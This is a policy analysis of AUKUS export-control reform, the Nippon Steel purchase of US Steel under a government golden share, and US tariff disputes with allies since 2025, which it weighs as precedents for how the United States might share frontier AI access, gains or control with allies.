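ITAR, the rules on exporting military technology, apply to drawings and advice as well as weapons. The researcher Tom Corben says these controls can determine whether an Australian technician "is even allowed to look at that technology" (Export Compliance Daily, *AUKUS nations should exempt more tech from trade controls, researcher says*, 2025).

The Bush administration signed defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007. The British treaty took effect in April 2012, and the State Department issued the rule for the Australian one a year later, in *Implementation of the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2013). A shipment under the treaties had to serve an approved purpose, such as a joint military operation or a particular research programme. The sending and receiving companies both had to belong to an approved community, mark the goods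 and check them against a list of excluded technologies. A British firm that wanted to use the same part in an unapproved project still needed a licence, so most firms kept applying for licences, which they already knew how to do. The treaties "have not delivered the anticipated benefits", according to the conservative Heritage Foundation's *How to Expand Defense Trade Cooperation*.

Congress also added both countries to the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal grouping of trusted suppliers, but this did little to free up trade. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney therefore describes AUKUS as at least the "third bite" at reforming export controls for the two allies.

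The same researchers found that much of the resistance came from below the political level. Presidents and senators favoured reform in general, but left the details to the State Department's licensing office, a Pentagon security agency and congressional committee staff, who had their own ideas about what AUKUS was for. These officials also have good reason to be cautious, since a leak is more likely to end their careers than a slow licence is. An AGI partnership would need approvals from similar people, even if it had strong support in Congress.

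### What Congress asked for in return

The clearest vote on Pillar II came in March 2023, when the House voted 393 to 4 to require the State Department to report on how it was carrying out the technology work. The bill was easy to support because it didn't share any technology. The exemption was part of the NDAA for fiscal 2024, which passed the Senate 87 to 13 and the House 310 to 118 in December 2023. Members had many other reasons to support or oppose such a large bill, including a disputed extension of surveillance powers.

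The exemption depended on three steps:

- Britain and Australia had to have export controls comparable to America's and exempt American firms in return.
- The State Department had to certify to Congress that they had done this.
- The department then had to drop the licence requirement for most military trade among the three countries.

To qualify, Australia made it an offence to give controlled technology to most foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia, though Americans and Britons were exempt. An Australian physicist might now need a permit to show a design to an Indian colleague in the next office. Australia therefore got freer trade with the United States partly by accepting tighter limits on its dealings with most other countries. The 2025 National Security Strategy offers other allies a similar bargain.

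Harris (2024) reported in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* that the State Department sent Congress an update in April 2024 but did not yet certify Australia and the United Kingdom. According to the Atlantic Council, the department certified them in August, when it found their export controls comparable and confirmed that both had exempted American firms. Their exemption from US export controls began on 1 September.

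Trump's State Department finalised an expanded version of the rule in December 2025. Its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) also let contractors move some equipment without a new licence when they support the three countries' forces in other parts of the world. The department refused a request to include Canada because Congress had not listed it. Officials did not treat being a close ally as enough, though Canada has an older exemption of its own with different terms.

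### Sending an AI sensor from Rhode Island to Adelaide

The exemption is section 126.7 of ITAR. Suppose a company in Rhode Island makes an undersea sensor that uses AI to pick out a submarine's sound from the noise of whales and cargo ships, and wants to send it to a company in Adelaide. A checklist from the Bureau of Industry and Security has three questions.

*Where is it going?* The destination has to be in Australia, Britain or the United States, so Adelaide qualifies.

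The American company must be registered with the State Department, and the Australian one must be an "Authorized User", meaning it has applied through its own government and passed a check by both governments. In this example, both companies qualify.

The shipment fails the requirement that the sensor not be on the Excluded Technology List. The list, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, covers the main kinds of acoustic sensor for tracking submarines. The State Department (2014) defined these to include arrays that classify submarines in real time and operate below 20 kHz, as submarine-hunting sonar usually does. The list also covers related technical data and parts designed for the arrays, so the company would probably need a licence for the AI software too.

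Other undersea products do better. The table assumes that each shipment meets all the other conditions.

| What the company sends | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Acoustic array that classifies submarines | Yes |
| AI software written for that array | Probably |
| Sensor that finds submarines magnetically | No |
| Modem for sending messages underwater | No |
| System that lets undersea drones hunt together | No |

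The exemption has limits even for the magnetic sensor. The company could ship it to Adelaide but couldn't use the exemption to have it manufactured there, because the US government classes it as significant military equipment. Very valuable deals also need a licence, according to the eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, and Congress has to be told about them. The United States also keeps a veto over where the technology goes next. The Adelaide company would need American permission to sell Japan the sensor, or anything it made from American technical data received under the exemption.

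The company can apply for a licence for the acoustic array under a faster process. The State Department took an average of 16.6 days to process such requests for excluded items. That is quick for hardware that will spend 20 years at sea, but it could be an obstacle for AI software that engineers update every week, unless the licence covers future versions.

The rest of the excluded list gives a good idea of what Washington most wants to keep. It names the F-22 fighter and covers most missile technology. For several kinds of weapon, including missiles and crewed submarines, it specifically excludes design and manufacturing know-how. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be letting an ally use a finished model while withholding the methods for training one.

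Military items that fit no existing category go into a catch-all category, and everything in it is also excluded unless the State Department decides otherwise. A new kind of AI weapon could easily start there.

The exemption also didn't help when Commerce shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, because it removes only the need for ITAR licences and Commerce has separate rules. That month, an approved British defence company could receive many American weapon parts without a licence but couldn't log in to Fable.

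### How much trade the exemption covers

The government and its critics give different figures for how much the list excludes. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia and found that the list would block about 18% of them. *Even with intended reforms, US defence trade rules threaten AUKUS cooperation*, from the United States Studies Centre, puts the excluded share at 30% of defence trade among the three countries. Both figures could be right, because if excluded items tend to be expensive, they will make up a larger share of trade than of licence requests.

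According to the United States Studies Centre, 25 of those 30 percentage points come mainly from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement in which countries agree to limit the spread of missiles. The other five come from decisions by the three governments to withhold something for their own legal or political reasons. Most of the gap therefore has little to do with distrust of Australia. Frontier AI currently has no equivalent agreement, which should make sharing a little easier.

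The number of approved companies has grown quickly. Naval Technology reported an early count of 344 in Australia and 98 in Britain, and by December 2025 the total was over 700. By mid-2026 Australia alone had about 620, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026). Australian companies had sent nearly 2,500 notices of planned transfers, and the exemption had helped them export more than A$460 million of goods and technology without permits.

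Companies clearly find this exemption more useful than the treaties. But these are exports from Australia to Britain and the United States, so they don't measure how much American technology has reached Australia. They are also small, averaging about A$180,000 each if every notice led to a transfer.

### Submarines, shipyards and the 2023 Republican hold

The hardest fight in Congress was over Pillar I, under which the US would sell Australia at least three Virginia-class attack submarines from the early 2030s. In July 2023 Roger Wicker, then the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, held up the legislation to authorise the sale. More than 20 Republicans in Congress told Biden that the plan would "unacceptably weaken" the American fleet unless production increased. Shipyards were building about 1.2 attack submarines a year and needed to build about 2.3 to supply both navies.

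Wicker supported AUKUS but objected that every submarine sold to Australia would leave the US Navy one short until the shipyards could replace it. Biden asked Congress for about $3.4 billion for submarine production in October, the Republican opposition eased, and Congress authorised the sale in the December defence bill. Before any transfer, though, the president must certify that it won't degrade America's undersea capabilities, so a president who dislikes the deal can stop it by withholding certification.

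Australia also promised to pay US$3 billion to expand American submarine production, and Congress passed a separate provision allowing the Pentagon to accept the money. Australia planned to pay US$2 billion of it by the end of 2025, years before it is due to receive a submarine. Australian critics complain that nothing guarantees a refund if a future president refuses to certify the sale. For American politicians, the arrangement was close to ideal burden-sharing because the ally paid early and the money went to American shipyards.

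In May 2026 the three defence ministers welcomed a proposal that Australia buy three submarines already in service, instead of a mix of new and used ones. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026) presents this as a way to simplify maintenance and save money. The proposal also helps with the Republican objection, since the US Navy would get every new submarine, though it would still lose the three it sold.

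### The Pentagon review of 2025

In June 2025, Trump's Pentagon began a review of AUKUS led by Elbridge Colby. He had publicly worried that the United States might not have enough attack submarines for a war over Taiwan, so selling some seemed hard to reconcile with his doctrine. That August, *Lawmakers exhort Trump* (Zhang, 2025) reported that members of both parties had urged the administration to preserve the pact.

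Trump settled the matter in October, before the review was finished. He said at a White House meeting with the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that the submarine plan was going "full steam ahead". The two leaders signed an agreement on critical minerals the same day, so Australia had something else to offer. The Pentagon completed its review in December and endorsed the pact, but did not publish the review.

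AUKUS survived a change of president and a sceptical reviewer, even though no treaty required the United States to go through with it. The law, the Australian payments and the support in Congress probably all helped. The case offers allies only limited reassurance, though, because Australia spent about four months not knowing whether a programme at the centre of its defence policy would continue, and the outcome seems to have depended heavily on one man's decision.

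Members of Congress have kept looking for ways to share more technology. Robertson (2024), in *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*, reported that two senior House Republicans thought the remaining limits could hurt America's competition with China. A year later the Senate added to its fiscal 2026 defence bill a measure to give AUKUS more flexibility, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

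In its summary of the fiscal 2027 bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee promises to "revitalize" AUKUS by designating an assistant secretary of defense. Giving one senior official clear responsibility could help speed up the approvals that the United States Studies Centre complained were slow. Australian officials have been lobbying congressional staff to use the 2027 bill to exempt more missile-related items from licensing. A separate House bill, H.R. 3068, would loosen the missile rules for AUKUS partners and end the presumption that officials should refuse such exports to NATO members and some other allies, according to Congress Docket.

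Some conservatives want to share defence technology with more allies than Britain and Australia. In July 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026) proposed a "TRUST bubble" of close allies with easier access to American defence technology. Heritage is influential among Trump's supporters, so its proposal suggests that an America First politician could defend sharing weapons technology with more countries. However, the proposal is about defence exports and gives no ally a say in American decisions.

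### What Pillar II has produced

David Nockels, the Australian official in charge of Pillar II, says that people often ask him what it is delivering. In the Australian Department of Defence webinar he firmly rejected the charge that it had made no progress in five years, and said that much of the work was classified. He gave two public examples involving AI:

- In July 2025, during an exercise, an Australian P-8 patrol aircraft used the partners' AI algorithms for the first time. They helped the crew process data from Australian, British and American sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines.
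- The three countries put jointly developed AI models on robotic systems and demonstrated how these could disrupt an amphibious landing.

Nockels also described an operator in Australia controlling a British undersea drone in British waters, along with joint tests of hypersonic vehicles and quantum clocks.

These results are useful, but they come from demonstrations and exercises with specialised AI. Software that sorts sonar signals is much less capable than a general model such as Mythos, and far less risky to share. The results are good evidence that the United States will develop narrow military AI with allies, but weak evidence that it would give them the weights of a frontier model.

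Larger results may come from the first "signature project", which the defence ministers announced in May 2026. The three countries will develop sensors, weapons and other equipment for undersea drones, with deliveries starting in 2027. Britain is contributing more than £150 million, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). At first each country will develop its own equipment, which the other two will be able to buy. Joint development and production will come later.

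Peter Dean and Alice Nason argued in June 2025 that Pillar II was failing and that regulatory changes were being treated as a substitute for military capabilities. Sofi, who also criticised the closed start of the Genesis Mission, agreed nine months later. Corben objected to the excluded list as first proposed, calling it "an exemption from the exemption" because it covered many of the technologies Pillar II most needed. The State Department shortened the list before the exemption took effect.

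More recent assessments are more favourable but still cautious. Edel (2026), in *AUKUS Turns Five*, credits the partners with building a framework for deterrence but thinks they have yet to prove that it works. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, likewise finds important mechanisms in place and says the test will be whether Pillar 2 delivers.

Nockels has an interest in presenting his programme as a success, and outside critics can't see the classified work. But five years after the announcement, the first major joint project had not yet delivered anything. Even if the classified work is impressive, it doesn't help an ally that needs AI for its hospitals or power grid.

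### Would the same reasons work for frontier AI?

Fear of China was the main reason both parties supported AUKUS. Australia can also offer a submarine base near Perth, which the United States can't build at home. American submarines are due to begin rotating there in 2027. The United States Studies Centre says the United States no longer has the industrial capacity or the technological lead to secure the region alone.

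Frontier AI fits this argument less well. The United States has the leading developers, and their models don't depend on access to a base in Perth. The risk of Chinese spying is also a reason not to share the technology. Allied help would matter more for specialised military models. Australian sonar recordings could improve an American submarine detector, for example, but would do little for a model trained mostly on text and computer code.

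Refusing to share can also backfire. American reluctance to share advanced radar technology helped push South Korea to develop its own, according to the United States Studies Centre, and South Korean companies now sell it to Poland. An American politician who wants allies to keep buying American AI could reasonably cite this case as a reason to share.

Britain and Australia are also among America's closest intelligence partners and have handled its secrets for decades, which makes a senator's vote in their favour much easier to defend. But Sofi notes that the United States and Australia don't recognise each other's security clearances, so a researcher may need vetting twice. Despite their close ties with America, both countries were affected by the June 2026 shutdown, and Britain lost early access to new models that September. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have far more to offer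 in chipmaking but aren't among these closest intelligence partners, so the most useful partners in AI may not be the ones Congress trusts most.

Australia's money was persuasive because shipyards were short of capacity and the payments were large enough to matter. Three billion dollars would matter much less to a frontier AI project that could cost hundreds of billions, and private investors already fund the leading companies. An ally could get more political value by paying for something visible in a particular state, such as a power plant for a data centre. A government-run project would need allied money more, because Congress would otherwise have to fund the whole project.

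In one respect AI should be easier to share than submarines. If the navy sells a submarine to Australia, it can't use that submarine in a war. If an American company sends Australia a copy of a model, the company still has the model. Wicker's objection would therefore apply to the chips that run the model, which are scarce, but not to the model itself. (The advantage disappears if politicians think that being the only country with AGI is what makes it valuable.)

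AUKUS also left American forces under American command, so it avoided the objection that would be hardest to answer in a proposal for shared control of AI. Australia will command its own submarines, but it gets no vote on how the United States uses the rest of its fleet. If anything, Washington has sought influence over its allies' decisions. In July 2025 Colby reportedly pressed Australia and Japan to say what they would do in a war over Taiwan. Under an AGI plan with an allied veto, Congress would have to accept a limit that nobody proposed in AUKUS.

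AUKUS is therefore evidence that Congress would share access. It is also some evidence that Congress would share gains, since Australian and British companies get work and can sell more easily to the American military. It is not evidence that Congress would share control. AUKUS is also only one case, and American politicians already trusted these two allies more than most, so Germany or Japan should probably expect less.

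Even Britain and Australia waited 17 years after signing the trade treaties for an exemption that companies found useful. An ally that waited that long for frontier AI could get its licence after AGI had arrived. It would do better to ask now for a standing exemption from Commerce's controls on AI models, with a published list of exclusions.

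## Nippon Steel and US Steel, a case of allied investment under American control

In June 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14 billion. The American government received a single share, which pays no dividends but lets the president veto many of the company's most important decisions. Nippon is entitled to all the profits.

The steel case is a better test than AUKUS of whether sharing gains without sharing control is politically acceptable in the United States, because it concerns what allied companies may own, while AUKUS mostly concerns the technology they may receive. The two sides took 18 months to reach these terms, and both Joe Biden and Donald Trump had promised to stop the sale.

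### Opposition from both parties

Nippon announced a bid of $55 a share for US Steel on 18 December 2023. The offer was 40% above the market price and valued the company at $14.9 billion including debt. Cleveland-Cliffs, an American rival, had offered $35 a share that August. US Steel's shareholders approved Nippon's bid by a large majority in April 2024, according to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review.

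The United Steelworkers union objected immediately. Its leaders complained that nobody had consulted them and doubted that Nippon would honour the union's contract. They preferred Cleveland-Cliffs as the buyer, and the union had assigned that company its right to bid, according to a Japan Forum on International Relations study that favours Nippon's purchase. An arbitration board ruled in September 2024 that Nippon had met its obligations under the contract, but the union's leaders still opposed the deal.

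Three Democratic senators, Bob Casey and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania and Sherrod Brown of Ohio, wanted US Steel to stay American-owned. The Republican Vance (2024), in *Letter to US Steel re Proxy Statement*, wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to check whether the company's statement to its shareholders complied with the law. Trump promised in January 2024 to block the sale, and Biden said in March that US Steel had to remain "domestically owned and operated". The company is based in Pittsburgh, and both parties badly wanted to win Pennsylvania that November.

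### Why CFIUS could not agree

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, the committee that checks foreign purchases for security risks, and its members include the departments of Defense, State and Commerce. The committee considers the threat, meaning what the buyer might do, and the vulnerability, meaning how badly that would hurt the United States. If it finds a risk, it can approve the purchase on conditions set out in a national security agreement. Only the president can prohibit a purchase. Courts can review whether the process was fair, but not the president's finding that a purchase threatens national security.

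It was hard to show that the deal threatened national security. Japan hosts more than 50,000 American troops, and the Japan Forum says US Steel supplies no steel to the Pentagon. CFIUS worried instead that Nippon might let American production decline. *Despite revamped proposals, Nippon Steel deal on track to be blocked* (Alper, 2024) describes a 29-page letter in which the committee doubted that Nippon would keep its promise to spend $1.3 billion on ageing mills if the market weakened. Tatiana Sullivan, a former CFIUS official at the Defense Department, told Alper that these concerns reflected a general inability to predict markets, not a specific threat that Nippon would harm national security. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Defense, Justice, State and Treasury departments reportedly did not share the other agencies' objections.

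The agencies made no joint recommendation by their deadline of 23 December 2024, which left the decision to Biden. He prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (Biden, 2025), cited credible evidence that Nippon "might take action that threatens to impair" national security, but did not specify the action. In *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition* (Biden, 2025), he called a domestically owned steel industry an essential security priority. No foreign buyer could meet that standard, however close an ally, and a future president could apply it to AI.

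The companies sued, and Nippon Steel (2025) called the order "a political decision". Nippon faced a $565 million penalty if the purchase failed, according to USAGM, the US government's international broadcasting agency, which gave the company a financial reason to keep fighting.

### What the golden share can block

In February 2025 Trump said that Nippon would invest in US Steel instead of buying it, but Nippon never gave up its aim of owning the whole company, according to Fortune (2025). Trump ordered a new CFIUS review in April and approved the purchase on 13 June. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (Federal Register, 2025), kept Biden's finding that the purchase might threaten national security, but added a finding that a security agreement could adequately reduce the risk.

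The agreement itself is confidential, but the companies published its main terms. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, list several rules about who may run US Steel:

- A majority of the directors must be US citizens.
- The chief executive and other key managers must be US citizens.
- Three independent directors must supervise compliance and report to the US government as well as to the board.

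The government holds a golden share, a special share that carries vetoes without majority ownership. The share also lets the government appoint one more independent director, and US Steel had to write the vetoes into its charter. The table summarises the text quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*.

| US Steel needs the government's consent to | Until |
|---|---|
| Close, idle or sell its Granite City works in Illinois | June 2027 |
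| Cut employees' base salaries | June 2030 |
| Close, idle or sell any other production site | June 2035 |
| Reduce, waive or delay the promised investment | No end date |
| Change its name, leave Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad | No end date |
| Make a significant purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | No end date |
| Reject the government's advice on trade cases | No end date |
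| Let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a market index | No end date |
| Accept direct aid from the Japanese government | No end date |
| Make major changes in how it obtains raw materials and steel | No end date |
| Amend its charter | No end date |

Some of these have exceptions. For example, US Steel can idle a plant temporarily and borrow from Japanese public lenders on commercial terms. Friedman and colleagues add that the government can block the company from moving production or jobs abroad.

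The price rule shows how far the vetoes go beyond defence. If the index averages $900 a ton, US Steel's spot sales can't average less than $765 without permission. This gives American rivals some protection from a price war with a company whose new owner is wealthy.

The charter names Trump and requires written consent from him or his designee while he is in office. After that, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. According to S&P Global (2025), the charter also bars anyone connected with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace US Steel's management, from acting as Trump's designee. Investors in an AGI company might want a similar rule to keep people with ties to a competing developer from using the veto.

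Nippon promised to invest $10.8 billion by 2028. Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) lists the main items as $3.1 billion for Gary in Indiana, $3 billion for Big River in Arkansas and $2.4 billion for the Mon Valley near Pittsburgh. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that he knew of no earlier case in which CFIUS had required capital spending or a company had issued stock to the government. But he thought much of the agreement resembled what CFIUS often does.

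### How Washington has used its powers

American control was first tested within three months, when US Steel announced in September 2025 that it would close its Granite City steelworks, which employed 800 people. The Trump administration vetoed the closure, and the company complied, according to *Tools of Statecraft*.

If a plant like this loses $100 million a year, Nippon bears the whole loss while the government gets credit for saving the jobs, so the government has little reason to consider the cost. When the Granite City veto expires in June 2027, Nippon will learn whether Washington keeps to the limits it agreed to.

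In a letter to the company that November, Trump (2025) designated William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary who later promoted the AI exports programme, to exercise the vetoes. Trump also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to US Steel's board.

In 2026 the golden share became an issue in the union's contract talks. The old contract expired around the start of September, and the two sides extended it by 30 days. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a republished Bloomberg Law article, quotes a law professor who thought the share helped the union, because the company already needed permission to move jobs overseas. But the share doesn't stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants inside the United States, which was one of the union's main fears. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*,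 wrote that the share put Trump in a difficult position. Because he can veto the company's decisions, he will probably get some of the blame when its workers are unhappy.

In November 2026, the promised investment was visible at the Edgar Thomson mill near Pittsburgh, which had seemed close to closing two years earlier. Japanese engineers were upgrading the mill, and workers were clearing land there for a rolling mill as long as five football fields (Davis, *Japan Attempts to Revive an American Industrial Icon*, 2026).

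### What changed the outcome

Four explanations are plausible: the election ended, local workers came round, Nippon offered more money, and Washington got a veto.

The election explains why so many politicians opposed the bid in 2024, but the opposition continued after the election. In December 2024, Trump repeated his promise to block the bid, and Biden blocked it in January 2025. Biden had publicly sided with the union for almost a year and may have felt bound by that. Trump had made a similar promise, but he had a full term in which to reconsider.

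Local support kept the bid alive. When the Biden administration prepared to block it in September 2024, US Steel warned that it would shut ageing blast furnaces without Nippon's money, and employees rallied in Pittsburgh. CFIUS then let Nippon refile, which moved the decision past the election. *Biden will decide whether US Steel can be sold* (Boak, Levy and Khalil, 2024) reported that by December a growing number of conservatives supported the purchase, as did some local officials and union members. Republicans in Congress later lobbied Trump in private. The union's national leaders never dropped their opposition. Its president, David McCall, complained that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

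Nippon also raised its investment pledge from $2.7 billion to $10.8 billion, which gave Trump something to announce in several states. The government's veto over cuts to that investment addressed CFIUS's worry that Nippon might break its promises, which more money alone would not have done.

Shortly before Biden's decision, Nippon reportedly offered the government a veto over cuts in production capacity, but Biden still rejected the purchase. Trump got a wider veto and put himself in charge of it. He told reporters that the golden share "gives you total control", according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). According to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, he had also suggested that it gave the American people a 51% stake, although Nippon was buying the whole company. He called the purchase a "partnership", which made it easier to approve a deal he had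 promised to stop.

Several of these things changed at about the same time, so one case can't show how much each mattered. Most likely, the purchase needed a president willing to change his mind, and the money and the veto let him present the change as a victory.

### Japanese investments that drew little opposition

According to the Japan Forum, Nippon entered the American market in 1984 and had a substantial interest in 11 facilities by the time of the bid. One of them, Standard Steel, was in Pennsylvania, the same swing state as US Steel. None of these investments seems to have caused a national dispute like the one over US Steel. Much of the resistance to the 2023 bid therefore probably came from US Steel's famous name, the union's preference for another buyer and the election, more than from Japanese ownership.

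In a similar case in AI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI in 2025 and owned roughly a tenth of it by the end of the year. Trump had welcomed SoftBank's chief executive to the White House that January to announce a plan for American data centres. Later that year, Japan's government promised far more investment in the United States as part of a trade deal. American politicians often welcome allied money when it pays for something new and doesn't buy control of a well-known American company.

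### Could foreign shareholders in AGI accept the same terms?

Suppose Japanese, British and Canadian funds together own 30% of an American AGI company under Bostrom's plan. The US government could hold a golden share that lets it veto moving the model's weights abroad, cutting the security budget or releasing a model it considers dangerous. It could also require American citizens in the key jobs, and the funds would still collect 30% of the dividends.

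These terms could probably overcome domestic resistance. An America First politician could tell voters that foreigners were paying for data centres in Ohio while American officials kept the final say. The president could also approve the terms through CFIUS without a new law from Congress. Judging by SoftBank's stake, small holdings may not need a golden share.

*Tools of Statecraft* argues that golden shares suit purchases of moderate risk. A veto may not make a very dangerous investment safe, and if an investment carries little risk, the prospect of government interference may only drive the investor away. A foreign takeover of OpenAI would be very dangerous and would almost certainly fail whatever the buyer offered, while a Norwegian pension fund with 1% of an AGI company would pose little risk. The steel terms are therefore most useful for large minority stakes, such as the 20% or so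 that Bostrom would allow a single country.

Allied governments would give up a lot under such terms. The published terms gave Japan's government no rights over US Steel. A British fund with 20% of an AGI company would likewise be unable to stop a reckless deployment, and a British minister would have even less influence. Ownership also doesn't guarantee access. If Japanese investors had held shares in Anthropic in June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter would still have barred them from Fable.

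The gains would also go to shareholders. Nippon's shareholders benefit from US Steel's profits, while the Japanese government gets at most some tax. An allied government that wanted all its citizens to benefit from AGI profits would need to invest through a public fund. The bar on direct Japanese aid to US Steel suggests that Washington might let such a fund buy ordinary shares but refuse a subsidy that came with special treatment.

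Foreign minority shareholders in an AI company might be safer than Nippon in one respect, because American shareholders would lose money alongside them. When Washington kept Granite City open, Nippon was the only shareholder that paid for it. If Washington delayed an AGI model and the company lost $50 billion in profit, foreigners who owned 20% would lose $10 billion, but American shareholders would lose $40 billion and would complain to their senators.

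Foreign shareholders would still have to worry that the next president might reopen the deal. In his order, Biden reserved the right to issue further orders about US Steel. Trump cited that clause when he reopened the case, and his own order contains the same one. A CFIUS approval with such a clause would therefore be a weak substitute for the promise against forced sales that Bostrom wants.

### Where AI differs from steel

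The steelworkers' union and Pennsylvania's status as a swing state made the opposition to Nippon Steel louder, but they also gave the company local people to persuade, which it could do by holding town halls in the Mon Valley and promising money for a particular mill. The leading AI companies employ far fewer people, many of them in California, which presidential candidates rarely contest. A foreign investor in one of them might therefore meet less opposition but find fewer local supporters. It could try to win support by paying for a data centre or power plant in a state like Pennsylvania.

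US Steel also needed outside money more than a leading AI company does. It said it didn't have the resources to modernise its mills on its own, and refusing Nippon risked closures. A leading AI company can raise money from American investors, so Washington can be more selective about foreign ones.

The security risks are different too. A president can easily see whether a steel mill is still open, but a model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and a director or engineer could pass on valuable research without the company closing or selling anything. The golden share's veto over corporate decisions does little to prevent that, so for AI the rules on who may see technical information would matter more. AI companies also do classified work for the American government, which has separate rules on foreign ownership of such contractors.

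Concentrated voting control could make it easier to share gains with allies. US Steel's shareholders could sell the whole company to the highest bidder, so its buyer got control as well as profits. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the founders hold a majority of the votes through special shares. Foreigners could buy shares that carry a large part of its profits and still be unable to outvote the founders. This would give politicians worried about foreign control less to object to, but it would also leave allies with almost no influence over the company.

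Washington may not offer the terms of the steel deal again. Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement* warns that the case may not be typical because the purchase attracted so much political attention. The administration's investment policy of February 2025 also calls for an end to open-ended security agreements, and the golden share has no end date. But an AGI company would attract at least as much attention as US Steel, and a president would have even more reason to want a permanent veto over it.

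## Tariff and alliance disputes since 2025 and their effect on technology deals

When Nippon Steel completed its purchase of U.S. Steel in June 2025, Japan was still negotiating with the United States over tariffs on most Japanese exports to the country. Five weeks later, Japan settled the dispute, partly by promising to fund $550 billion of projects in the United States, including AI projects. South Korea made a similar promise. Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025, but the United States suspended it within three months. Trade disputes have therefore sometimes blocked technology cooperation, but more often they have led allies to promise investment in the United States.

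### The disputes in order

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | Trump announces "reciprocal" tariffs on nearly every country, including 25% for South Korea, 24% for Japan, 20% for the EU and 10% for Britain. A week later he pauses the higher rates |
| 8 May 2025 | Britain agrees a trade deal that lowers some tariffs but keeps the 10% rate on most goods |
| 22–30 July 2025 | Japan, the EU and South Korea each accept a 15% rate on most goods and promise investment or purchases |
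| 17–21 January 2026 | Trump threatens eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, then withdraws the threat |
| 26 January 2026 | Trump threatens to raise South Korea's rate to 25% |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules that the emergency law behind the April tariffs does not authorise tariffs |
| June 2026 | Trump threatens a 100% tariff on French wine over France's digital services tax |

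Allies' offers in the tariff negotiations included AI from the start. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, and *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) discusses this commitment alongside Japan's.

The Greenland dispute did the most damage to the alliance itself. Trump wanted Denmark, a NATO member, to give up the territory. He threatened Denmark, Britain, France, Germany and four other countries with a 10% tariff from February, rising to 25% in June, until Denmark agreed to sell. Most of them had already made tariff deals with him, on their own or through the EU. In response, the European Parliament suspended work on approving the EU's deal. Trump dropped the threat four days after making it, following talks with NATO's secretary general.

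The Supreme Court's ruling limited the president's ability to impose tariffs quickly. The emergency law had let Trump announce a tariff on an ally and sign it the same day. He replaced the lost tariffs with temporary ones under a trade law that caps them at 15% and lets them last 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling did not affect tariffs on cars and steel, which rest on a different law.

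The threat against French wine revived an idea from December 2019, when Trump's first administration proposed tariffs of up to 100% on French sparkling wine and other goods over the same tax, which falls on large technology companies' revenue from local users. By August 2026, Washington was warning Britain that its threat of a 100% tariff was "not a bluff", according to Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*.

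### Britain's suspended technology deal

The United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. On AI, the two governments planned joint research with shared computing time and promised to promote exports of chips, data centres and models. They also wanted the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart to work together to understand the most advanced models.

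None of this binds either side or commits any money. Unusually, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* takes effect only "alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the trade deal of May 2025. The memorandum sets no test for substantive progress, so Washington can decide for itself when Britain has done enough, and it arguably broke no promise when it stopped work on the deal.

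British officials confirmed the suspension on 16 December. American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and limits on food imports, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). British ministers said at the time that they would not negotiate away the tax or the digital rules.

Britain's position has since softened. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported that, days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats reassured Trump's officials that he would not target American technology companies. In August his government said it was willing to discuss the tax. This may be a smaller concession than it sounds, because Britain reportedly wants to replace the tax only once a global solution is in place, which is roughly what it has said since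 2020.

Talks on the technology deal had restarted by February 2026, but in late October the tax and the safety rules were still unresolved, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. American companies had promised £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, and some of those pledges have fallen through.

Peter Kyle, Britain's business secretary, was much more positive about the deal in June, crediting it with £300 billion of commercial activity (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). That is almost ten times what the companies pledged, so he was presumably counting a lot of business that would have happened anyway. But if he is even partly right, companies can trade in AI without a working agreement between governments.

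### What Japan and South Korea agreed to pay for

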